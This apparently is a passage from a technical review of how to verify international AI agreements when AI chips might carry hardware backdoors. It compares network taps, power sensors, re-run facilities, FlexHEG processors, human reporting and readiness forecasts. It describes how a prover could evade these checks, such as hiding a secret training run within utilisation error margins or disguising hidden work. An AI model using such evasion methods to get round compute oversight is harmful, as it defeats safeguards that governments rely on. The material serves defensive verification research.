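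Huawei's chips have a more separate supply chain, but the United States would assume that China controlled them. If the other two suppliers each had a 10% chance of being under Chinese control, China would need only one of them for a majority, and the risk would be 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%, which is worse than relying on one of those suppliers alone. If all three chips had to agree, the risk would fall to 1%. Between rival states, requiring every chip to agree therefore protects much better against false statements than a majority vote, although it lets any one supplier block a true statement.

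### Comparing different makes of AI chip

Chips from several suppliers can also repeat the same AI work so that the results can be compared. Running everything on three suppliers' chips would triple the cost. Repeating a random 1% of the work on chips from each of two other suppliers would add only about 2%. This would expose a chip that often gave false results, but could easily miss one that rarely did.

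However, chips from different makers do not produce identical results, even when none of them has a backdoor. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Each maker's chips add up long lists of numbers in whatever order suits their circuits, so small differences are normal. These differences build up over a long training run, and two chips without backdoors can produce noticeably different models.

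The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, and a malicious chip could keep its changes within that allowance. The same problem affects Freivalds' check and the scrambling of inputs, since both rely on exact arithmetic. One remedy is to start both chips from the same saved point in the training run and compare only a short stretch, before the differences grow. Another is to use whole-number arithmetic, or to make every chip add in a fixed order. Either would allow exact comparison but would probably slow the chips down, and whole-number arithmetic does not suit all training.

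The prover would also have to make its work run on a competitor's chips. Much AI software depends on code written for one maker's hardware, and rewriting it for another can take skilled engineers months. The new version would then need its own testing, because errors caused by a bug in it would look much like false results from a chip.

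## Moving verification to separate devices

A verifier could leave the AI chip untrusted and observe it from outside with separate equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that on-chip verification uses the same hardware to do the work and to check it. A chipmaker that wants better security may have to accept a slower chip, a later release or different suppliers, all of which can reduce its sales. The designers of a separate device can put security first, and technicians can attach some of these devices to chips already in use. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing that many with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion.

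Two kinds of separate device, network taps and power sensors, are among the six layers of verification in Baker and colleagues' framework:

| Layer | Source of the evidence | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip functions | The AI chip's own reports | The AI chip |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | The taps and the analysis of their data |
| Power sensors | Electricity use and other physical measurements | The sensors, and trusted computers to re-run some of the work |
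| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Somebody who knows being willing to speak |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation by mistake | Accomplices being unable to lie consistently |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can find out | The agencies |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer could verify compliance alone if states fully implemented it. The technical layers are a long way from full implementation, and the group expects that a prover could get around them until research has made substantial progress.

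### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. The chips in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so taps between them would record much of what the cluster was doing. They would also record the kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU what to calculate.

The amount of data depends on where the tap is. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists an H100's bandwidth as about 3 terabytes a second to its memory, 900 gigabytes (GB) a second over the direct links to other chips, and 128 GB a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Taps on the memory or the direct links would give the fullest record, but they would be very hard to add because the memory is in the same package as the chip and the links are proprietary. Taps between servers are more practical but miss everything that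 stays inside a server.

Even at 100 GB a second, a tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. Over a 90-day training run, the data from one fully used connection would fill about 780,000 of these drives, so the tap would have to keep only a random sample. Keeping one part in 10,000 would take 78 drives.

In the procedure Baker and colleagues sketch, the verifier re-runs some of the recorded kernels on chips it trusts, to confirm that each instruction does what the chip's maker claims. It must then establish that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else, a problem nobody has solved. The verifier could predict what traffic the declared program should produce, or try to reconstruct the program from the kernels. Both are difficult, partly because almost all AI work looks like ordinary matrix multiplication from a single chip.

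Encrypting the traffic between chips, as confidential computing requires, strengthens on-chip verification but is another obstacle to using separate devices, because the verifier cannot read the encrypted data that the taps record. The owner would have to turn the encryption off or share the keys with a computer that both sides had secured.

#### A tap at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world. Their device would hash all the data entering and leaving and send the hashes to the verifier, while the prover kept the data. The verifier could later pick some hashes and require the prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work. The prover could not substitute other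 data, because its hash would not match. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

The design has no processor that both sides must trust. The hashes travel to the verifier as light in an optical fibre, and a passive splitter, which has no electronics, sends the prover an identical copy. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. Traffic can also carry hidden messages in details that do not affect its ordinary content, so the device would overwrite those details, in some cases with random numbers. The two sides would generate these numbers by a "coin flip". Each commits to a secret number before learning the other's, and a calculation combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

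Cankaya and colleagues present only a design, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They intend the device to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it would not directly stop the work. It also depends on guards or cameras to make sure nothing leaves by another route, since even a very large AI model fits on a few storage drives.

### Power sensors

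An electricity meter can measure a chip's activity without relying on anything the chip reports. Baker and colleagues would use meters for compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates a data centre's total computing and checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

In the simplest version, the meters only show how many hours each chip was active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

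chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The meter does not show utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

Suppose that 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, are active for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. The prover declares a training run of 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That run would account for almost all the chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 17.2 million of them at 50%, leaving about a fifth unexplained.

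If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation and the prover's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the prover can use the remaining fifth of its computation for a hidden run of about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, not far below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the verifier assumes 50%, an honest prover that manages only 40% will be unable to account for some of the time it spent on declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could assume a high utilisation and give the prover technical help to reach it, but a rival state might not want to provide that help.

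A second version estimates the number of operations from the electricity used. This requires knowing how many operations the chip performs per unit of energy, which varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of memory traffic and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because this can be faster than fetching stored results, so they can perform more operations than the declared run needs.

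The third version compares power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. The verifier could calculate the expected pattern from a model of the chip or measure it by running the same work on similar chips, but a backdoor in those similar chips could distort the comparison. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a prover could compress its declared work into fewer chip-hours while preserving the pattern.

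More sensors would reduce the errors but cost more. A few standard meters can measure the power use of a whole data centre, though the reading then includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately may require changes to the servers. Inspectors would also have to look for power supplies that bypass the meters.

### Re-running declared work

Power sensors can show that a data centre did about as much computing as its owner declared, but not that it did the declared work. To check that, the verifier could re-run randomly chosen pieces of the work. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The verifier would start from one checkpoint, repeat the declared steps, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

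A successful re-run shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but the verifier also has to rule out that the prover fabricated the records without doing the training. Safeguards include requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data, and checking that each checkpoint performs unusually well on the data the model saw most recently. Choi and colleagues tested some of these methods in 2023, but Baker and colleagues consider the evidence limited and do not rule out new ways to cheat.

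The re-runs would take place in a data centre that both sides trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the prover would have to give access to its code, which a government might guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Ideally, the facility would report only whether the declaration was correct.

Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the building between the verifier and the prover. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so it would have reason to believe the results. The prover would control the outer room, block radio signals and search people as they left, so it could limit how much information got out. This arrangement would not require a neutral operator, but it is practical only because the facility can be small.

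The facility's AI chips could contain a backdoor, as in any neutral data centre. An exact re-run is easiest on the same model of chip the prover used, but the verifier may have most reason to distrust that model. The verifier could ask the prover to adapt its code to other chips, though this would take engineering work and introduce rounding differences. It could also simulate the prover's chip in software, but one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real chip, so it would suit only very small samples.

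The problem is still smaller than it would be in the prover's own data centre. The verifier can surround the suspect chips with processors and network equipment from suppliers it trusts, keep the prover from tampering with them, and compare some of their results with results from other makes of chip.

### A processor beside the AI chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the checking equipment next to the AI chip. In the design Petrie and colleagues describe, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", though several chips could share one enclosure and one processor. The processor observes the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip and checks them against agreed rules. For example, it could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else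 about the model.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data has to pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read. The verifier can then treat the AI chip largely as a black box. The most practical place for the interlock may be the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because other companies can already make replacements for it. An interlock there would handle much less data than one beside the chip's memory, but it would not observe traffic between chips in the same server.

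The interlock could also encrypt what leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's for the network connection, 3% for the direct links between chips and 11% for the memory.

#### Promises to the owner

The FlexHEG proposals are meant to reassure the chip's owner as well as the verifier. Anyone could examine the design, which should contain no hidden means of surveillance or control. Private data could stay inside the device, and the owner could decide whether to show anyone the signed statement. New rules would take effect only if the parties named in advance approved them. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. The circuit that does this would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

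These promises do not remove every form of outside control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months. If updates needed foreign governments' approval, those governments could stop the chip by withholding approval. A state that objects to kill switches would therefore probably object to this too.

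#### The enclosure and the state of development

The enclosure has to detect intrusion while letting out the heat of a chip such as Nvidia's B200, which uses up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that only four products on sale had the top rating in the American standard for tamper-resistant security devices. They thought states could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device was unknown. For verification, an enclosure that reveals tampering without preventing it may be enough, because a cheating prover would have to open many of them without leaving a trace.

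Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build the system into the leading AI chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones. They therefore favour parts that technicians can add to existing hardware, and aim for large-scale deployment by 2027.

The only existing prototype they mention takes detailed power measurements, one of the functions a complete system would need. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

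### How both sides could trust one device

A tap, sensor or guarantee processor could contain a backdoor of its own, so the prover and the verifier both need reason to trust it. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same device, keep it as simple as possible and perhaps design it together. Each side could watch the manufacturing and examine finished devices. The prover could also disconnect the devices from the internet and let supervised inspectors read their records on site.

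If both sides design the meter together, they have its design code and layout from the start and don't need to get them from a company that is reluctant to share them. The meter also avoids most of the commercial pressure that shapes an AI chip. It can therefore be made with an older manufacturing process, which produces larger features and lets inspectors find changes more reliably.

Choosing at random among identical copies protects against changes to individual devices. Suppose a factory makes 20 devices, the two sides choose one at random for use, and inspectors take the other 19 apart. If a saboteur has altered one device, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is the one in use. If the saboteur has altered two or more, inspectors will receive at least one of them. The saboteur's chance of succeeding undetected is at most 5%, provided that inspectors can recognise an altered device. The choice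 has to be made after production, using a method that neither side controls, such as the kind of coin flip Cankaya and colleagues describe.

Data centres would need far too many devices to destroy 19 for each one in use, so inspectors would have to take a sample, as they would with AI chips. But the sample of 2,995 would cost about $300,000 in sensors, at an assumed $100 each, compared with about $90 million in AI chips.

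Both sides would still have to review the shared design itself to find a backdoor in it, which is why a simple design matters so much.

### Thirty years of warhead inspection devices

Arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem since the late 1980s. An agreement to dismantle nuclear warheads may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation could prove this but would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and shows only a pass or a fail. The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not rigged the result.

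*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the main attempts. American researchers built a system for the Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The system checked six properties of an object using five computers. A later American version used one computer running Windows XP. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a device that compared an object's radiation with a stored measurement of a known warhead. The United Kingdom and Norway built two prototypes with simpler processors and published their software and circuit plans.

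By 2019, after about thirty years of work, none of these devices had won wide acceptance. A device had to satisfy the host enough to be allowed to measure secret objects, and it had to give the inspectors confidence in the result, which might mean letting them examine it afterwards. None had met both conditions. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics, since most of the devices used complex or proprietary parts even though their designers wanted them to be simple.

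#### A detector built on a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser's inspection device uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole circuit and built working copies of it transistor by transistor. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a limited processor leaves little room for hidden functions. They also think it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a backdoor that could defeat a device nobody had yet designed.

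The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count in each group, M<sub>i</sub>, with the count stored for the reference object, T<sub>i</sub>:

χ<sup>2</sup> = Σ (M<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / T<sub>i</sub>

The sum is small if the two objects are alike and large if they differ. In the test, the reference object was a radioactive cobalt-60 source, and the false object was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. In 150 measurements of each, the results fell into two clearly separate groups.

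This shows that a very simple computer can do the job, but not that two governments would accept it. The test used laboratory sources instead of warheads. The add-on boards that handle the detector's signals are new designs, so the argument from age does not apply to them. The 6502 is also still in production, so inspectors would have to confirm that a particular chip was old or that its circuit matched the known one. Kütt and Glaser planned to study ways of doing both.

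For AI, the approach is much better suited to power sensors than to network taps. The Apple device needs 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, so a similar computer could probably record a power reading every millisecond. A tap on a 100 GB-per-second connection would receive about 100,000 bytes for every tick of the 6502's clock. Processing that much data takes modern chips, unless simple optical parts can do most of the work.

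### What the verifier still has to trust

Separate devices greatly reduce the amount of hardware that both sides have to check. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a simple processor like the 6502. Separate devices also make cheating harder. A backdoor in an AI chip can easily change a reported number, but it cannot stop a hidden training run from using electricity and chip time.

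The new device may still be insecure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that specialised security hardware has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high certification. That was an accidental flaw in a commercial product, and a state would try much harder to plant a deliberate one in a device its rival relied on. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose avoiding any processor that both sides must trust, but they have worked this out only for a device that hashes traffic at the edge of a data centre.

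A backdoor in the AI chip can also cause problems even when the separate device works perfectly. The chip might make hidden work look like declared work from outside, or send information by a route that the device does not monitor. If a guarantee processor gets the contents of the AI chip's memory from the chip itself, it relies on the chip to report them accurately, as on-chip verification does. The devices are therefore most reliable when they measure something directly and the verifier knows how the chip should behave. To know this, the verifier needs at least the chip's true speed and energy use, and may have to delayer a few chips to find them.

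A prover that distrusts foreign chips also gets some protection. If it controls every link out of the building, it can check them for data that should not be leaving. But a device that only observes traffic cannot stop a chip from shutting itself down on a preset date.

Even without a backdoor, outside measurements are less precise than a trustworthy chip's own records. An error of 5% in a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Baker and colleagues expect such errors to become more serious over time, because developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of AI ability. Keeping errors small would also require very many devices, perhaps one for each of the millions of AI chips in data centres. The devices would not detect a secret data centre where nobody had installed them.

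### Evidence from people

Staff can reveal a secret data centre or training run regardless of which chips it uses. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, not counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Employees may also know about a backdoor. A chip manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's masks, because such a change needs several levels of approval and leaves a paper trail.

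A whistleblower programme has to let staff report violations without their employer finding out, and a government could be watching their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, where they could privately check the parts of the prover's declaration that concerned their own work. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that its length did not reveal who had reported something. An engineer who did not know about a violation could still notice that the declaration left out a project. Rewards, legal protection and asylum could encourage people to come forward.

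Interviews can also expose people who want to keep the secret, if their accounts conflict. An agreed list of topics would limit the risk to trade secrets. Intelligence agencies do not need the prover's cooperation, and they can look for sites it never declared. Their findings are harder to use in public, because other countries often cannot check them and an agency may not want to reveal its source.

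These methods work much better when more people know about a violation. Suppose 50 people know, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the prover confines the secret to five carefully chosen people, each with a 0.5% chance, it falls to 2.5%. The Crypto AG case shows that governments can limit a secret to a very small group for decades. A large training run would normally involve more people than that, but Baker and colleagues warn that the number may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

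Evidence from people is still valuable because a hardware backdoor cannot falsify it. To defeat this layer as well as the technical ones, a prover would have to keep silent its AI engineers and everyone who designed the backdoor, built it into the chips or knew how to use it.

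## How hard the responses are and what surveys leave out

Several overviews of AI verification rate the difficulty of hardware-enabled mechanisms, but most of the ratings cover building a mechanism and protecting it from the chip's owner. The overview by Baker and colleagues is the main one that also assesses the methods for finding a hidden circuit.

### Ambitious measures and open problems

Baker and colleagues list ways to secure each level of a verification system, from the verifier's own software down to the hardware, and mark the ones they consider technically ambitious. They mark almost every method that could reveal a hardware backdoor: delayering and scanning a sample of chips, verifying the circuit, overseeing production, formal verification, and red teaming, in which experts try to break the system. They leave secure boot unmarked, but only on the assumption that the hardware beneath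 it is secure. Disclosing the design is also unmarked, presumably because the obstacles are commercial and political.

They also give a separate list of open problems. It includes problems that are difficult, have received little work for their difficulty, and could matter a lot to verification. It excludes research that would create easily abused technology, such as better lie detectors. For on-chip verification, the list has four entries:

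- checking a scanned layout against the design code
- writing software that can tell what a chip is working on even if the prover disguises it
- developing open, thoroughly reviewed designs for security features such as secure boot
- getting those designs into the leading AI chips

Baker and colleagues say that working out a chip's true speed needs no significant research, yet their precise method for doing so with a dishonest designer involves delayering, which they mark as ambitious. Both claims can be true, because a measure can be ambitious without being an open problem. Delayering is not on the list of open problems, and chip companies already use it to investigate faults.

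Inspecting a whole AI chip probably now belongs on the list of open problems. Puschner and colleagues tested only very small chips, and Dorschel and colleagues did not describe the lookalike cells until 2026, after the list appeared.

The judgements come from a literature review and 18 confidential interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, computing hardware, machine learning and AI policy. For each method, the group looked for ways to cheat and then for remedies, and stopped when going further would have required a separate research project. The working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Its conclusion that states could eventually build six layers of verification means that the group found a plausible answer to every problem it identified, though many of those answers are untested.

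### Ansari's readiness scale

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use to describe how mature an invention is. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products (levels 7 to 9). "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research (levels 4 to 6). Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype (levels 2 and 3), and "speculative" ones are only concepts (level 1).

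He then asks which mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many states, and voluntary commitments by industry. Domestic regulators can mostly use existing tools, such as cloud companies' billing records and customer identity checks. A treaty would depend heavily on mechanisms that still need R&D, including on-chip metering, proof that a training run took place as declared, and hardware off-switches. Requiring several states to approve each training run cryptographically is useful mainly for treaties, and he rates it speculative.

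Ansari considers physical inspection both currently deployable and well suited to treaties, but he is rating visits to sites such as data centres and factories. He also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, and they say that level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Finding a hidden circuit would require destructive tests, so Ansari's rating offers little reassurance about backdoors.

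The ratings are Ansari's own, based on published work, and he chose the more cautious one when sources disagreed. He notes that he did not survey experts and that secret or proprietary work may be further ahead. Such ratings can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 he called software-based location tracking near-term, but by the end of November Nvidia reported using it on a large scale, though with cooperating customers. He rates tracking built into tamper-resistant hardware as still requiring R&D.

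Ansari also thinks there is a deadline, because governments can insist on new chip functions only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. In his pessimistic scenario this leverage has eroded by about 2032, and in his optimistic one by about 2036. He expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, which leaves almost no margin. The same trend would make the backdoor problem worse, because as China makes more of its own AI chips, the United States will have less influence over their design and reason to distrust more of them.

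### Estimates in years and probabilities

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, includes time estimates with its ratings. They rate the following mechanisms "medium" and estimate two to five years for the FlexHEG design, which puts a guarantee processor beside the AI chip; one to five years for tamper-proof chips, which stop working if someone opens them; and one to four years for the protected computing environments behind confidential computing.

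A medium rating means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The estimates assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the figures.

The online essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* is less hopeful. It estimates that fully tamper-proof hardware would take three to seven years to develop, counting from early 2026, and another three to five to install in major data centres, so widespread use would begin between about 2032 and 2037. Equipment that only reveals tampering, added to existing machines and combined with inspections, could be widespread between 2029 and 2033. Both estimates assume generous funding and help from chipmakers. The essay adds about a year if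 chipmakers wait for governments to write the rules.

These forecasts are not fully independent, because both Ansari and the essay rely on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ansari uses its estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms in general. The essay uses its estimate of four to eight years for hardware that could withstand a state, then subtracts a year for progress since the report. That subtraction is hard to justify, because the essay says work on FlexHEG has stalled.

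The essay also gives probabilities, which its author says rest largely on intuition. It estimates about a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% if governments create no demand for it. It gives about a 15% chance that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty involving hardware-enabled mechanisms by 2030, and about a 30% chance of any treaty between them if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029.

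None of these forecasts includes time to rule out backdoors. An enclosure can stop the owner from touching a chip, but it doesn't remove a hidden circuit already inside. Design review and sample inspection would lengthen the schedule, and some remedies, such as leaving out lookalike cells, can only be applied in a new chip. According to the essay, Nvidia introduces a new data centre design every one to two years, so a verifier that misses the deadline for one design could wait that long for the next.

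### The responses compared

The published ratings do not compare the responses to a hardware backdoor with one another. The columns marked with an asterisk in the table below are my judgements, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Response | Suspect it addresses* | Works on existing chips? | Largest demonstration | Main cost* | Remaining doubt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting finished chips | Foundry, shipper | Yes, but destroys the sample | 37 of 40 changes found on four small chips, the newest at 28 nm | Microscope time | Lookalike cells and newer processes |
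| Checking the design | Designer | Yes, if the designer discloses it | Outside reviews of two small security designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra | Disclosure of trade secrets | Functions hidden elsewhere on the chip |
| Trusted factory | Foundry | No | US Trusted Foundry programme, down to 12 nm | Extra controls on a commercial line | Whether a rival would trust the staff |
| Filling or locking the layout | Foundry | No | Twelve small test designs | About 18% more power | Small Trojans still fit |
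| Blocking triggers | Designer, including sellers of design blocks | No | One small microcontroller | Up to 8% more area | Needs one honest designer; misses backdoors without triggers |
| Several suppliers | Any supplier acting alone | Yes for comparing results, no for shared keys | A key-guarding device with over 100 processors | Adapting software to other chips | Shared foundries and tools |
| Separate devices | All three, but only for false reports | Yes | Early prototypes for AI | Devices, and a data centre both sides trust | Hidden work disguised as declared work |

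A backdoor inserted by a dishonest designer is the hardest kind to deal with. Design review addresses this threat directly, but the two reviewed designs in the table are tiny compared with an AI chip.

### What existing surveys leave out

Surveys of hardware security and of AI governance each cover part of the problem. Hardware-security researchers have studied malicious circuits in detail, but usually to protect a buyer or a chip company. Baker and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Jain and colleagues as a typical example, in which the untrusted party is the manufacturer or the company that assembles and tests the chips, and a 2014 survey by Bhunia and colleagues as an exception. Tests that compare chips against a "golden" reference chip also assume that someone can supply one without a backdoor.

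Sahu's survey covers design, fabrication and packaging, and includes dishonest designers among the threats. It defines a backdoor as a way to gain unauthorised access to a system, which fits the prover's fear of espionage and sabotage better than the verifier's fear of false reports. Its executive summary calls for policies to make the chip industry more trustworthy but does not mention AI verification.

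In their 2026 survey, Ilhan and colleagues consider a highly capable adversary and find that no single check is sufficient. This is a good reason to combine methods, but a negotiator would still need to know which combination is enough.

AI-governance surveys consider the right adversaries but cover hidden circuits much less. Ansari divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced groups and states. He argues that even a state could not secretly open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and that the more serious threat from states is a backdoor affecting a whole production run. Yet he mostly discusses attacks in which owners tamper with chips, and none of his 20 mechanisms is specifically for finding hidden circuits.

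Ansari's proposed standard has the same weakness. Borrowing from nuclear inspections, he says that it can be possible for a state to tamper with the hardware, as long as doing so leaves evidence. This is sensible for an owner who drills into a chip's package, but a circuit that was in the design from the start leaves no evidence of tampering.

O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They list open research questions for each mechanism. Their chapter on challenges has sections on physical tampering, privacy, practical constraints and future technology, but none on the supply chain. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions backdoors in one line and relies on FlexHEG's open design to address them, but an open design doesn't cover changes made at the foundry.

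Baker and colleagues come closest to covering the whole problem. In an appendix, they consider a dishonest designer, suggest ways to inspect chips faster and warn about decoy security modules. The appendix contains no estimate of how often inspectors would find a backdoor or how much a full inspection would cost, and no discussion of the largest published inspection experiments.

### What a fuller survey would need

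#### Adversaries and settings

A useful survey would start by separating cases by who designed, made and owns the chip. Ansari's scenarios distinguish domestic regulation from treaties, but an agreement between the United States and China would involve several of these cases, because which side has more to fear from a backdoor depends on who designed the chip. A method could deserve a good rating in one case and a poor one in another, so a single rating for each method would be misleading.

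#### Required confidence

A survey would also have to specify how certain the verifier wants to be. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as an example. Under the figures assumed earlier, a verifier that wanted to be 90% sure of compliance after a clean report could tolerate up to about a 41% chance that a violator controls a backdoor, compared with about 3% for one that wanted to be 98% sure. The first verifier might need very little chip inspection, while the second might never reach 98%.

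The estimate has to cover the whole verification system. Baker and colleagues point out that a system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a sensible cheater chooses the easiest way to evade it. An excellent test for added cells therefore helps little if the prover can use a lookalike cell and no other method would reveal the false reports.

#### Inspection at current chip sizes

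Results from small chips do not show how well inspection works on an 800 mm² chip made with a current process. A survey would need detection and false-alarm rates from at least part of such a chip, including the stacked memory. If nobody has measured these rates, the survey should state that and give a range instead of applying the 28 nm results. It should also report separately on added cells, replaced cells and changes in doping, since a method can detect one reliably and miss another.

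#### Cost per data centre

Inspecting a sample of chips could cost far more than the chips it destroys. In a data centre with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, a sample of 299 would cost about $9 million, or 0.3% of the $3 billion total. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved at 28 nm, photographing all 299 completely within six months would take about 2,000 electron microscopes. Assuming a price of $1 million each, the microscopes would cost $2 billion.

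If the verifier were worried only about a change made to every chip, it might examine five chips very thoroughly. That would take about 35 microscopes over the same six months, which would cost $35 million at the assumed price. The cost therefore depends much more on which attack the verifier wants to rule out than on the price of a chip. Finer chip features would raise both figures, while faster microscopes or partial scans would lower them.

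The cost also depends on whether data centres can share a sample. One sample might cover every data centre that received chips from the same production run. But a supplier could send altered chips to just one customer, and a verifier worried about that would need a sample from each site. For 20 data centres, the destroyed chips alone would cost about $180 million.

#### Disclosure

Every method that compares a chip with its design requires someone to provide the design. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing it, using a designer and foundry that the verifier trusts, or disclosing it through technology that keeps it confidential. They add that this technology would have to run on equipment that the verifier had other reasons to trust, so it cannot be the first step in establishing trust.

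Someone writing a survey could make this more concrete by asking chip companies which files they would show, to whom and under what conditions. The foundry, the memory makers and the firms that license design blocks would each have to be asked, because any of them could refuse. If they agreed to show only some files, the writer would have to work out which backdoors an inspector with those files could still miss.

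#### Tests by rival teams

The red team in the Puschner experiment chose its changes at random. A harder test would let attackers study the inspection method before choosing the change most likely to escape it. Some of the chips should be unaltered, so that inspectors could not succeed by flagging every chip. Other teams could plant a backdoor in the design code or try to make an AI chip's hidden work produce normal-looking power readings. For an agreement between rival states, each side would want its own experts to attack the methods the other proposed.

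Chipmakers do not seem to commission many outside security tests of their products. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely hire leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that it internally found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. Nvidia said it had no programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws, and companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A state could pay an attacker far more to keep a flaw secret.

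Baker and colleagues would begin with prototypes and pilot projects, then have intelligence agencies or entrants in an international contest attack them before mass production starts. This order makes sense because hardware is hard to repair after production. Publishing everything the attackers learned could help a cheating prover, so the group suggests publishing only some details.

### Who pays for the work

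The known funding is small. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, citing the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts the figure at about $4 million for November 2024 and names the Future of Life Institute as a second funder. These are probably the same grants. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy said it expected to provide $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, not all of it for verification.

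Even at the top of that range, the two rounds add up to $14.1 million, which would buy about 470 AI chips at $30,000 each. It is unclear how much of the money will go towards finding backdoors. There seems to be no public total for 2026.

FlexHEG has also received support from ARIA, a British government research agency, and its developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024. But according to the essay, no FlexHEG projects are currently active because of the high cost of hardware security and the lack of revenue from it. This makes Petrie and Aarne's aim of large-scale deployment by 2027 look unrealistic. Two start-ups are still working on related products, both aimed at tampering after delivery. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection that technicians can add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself if someone tampers with it.

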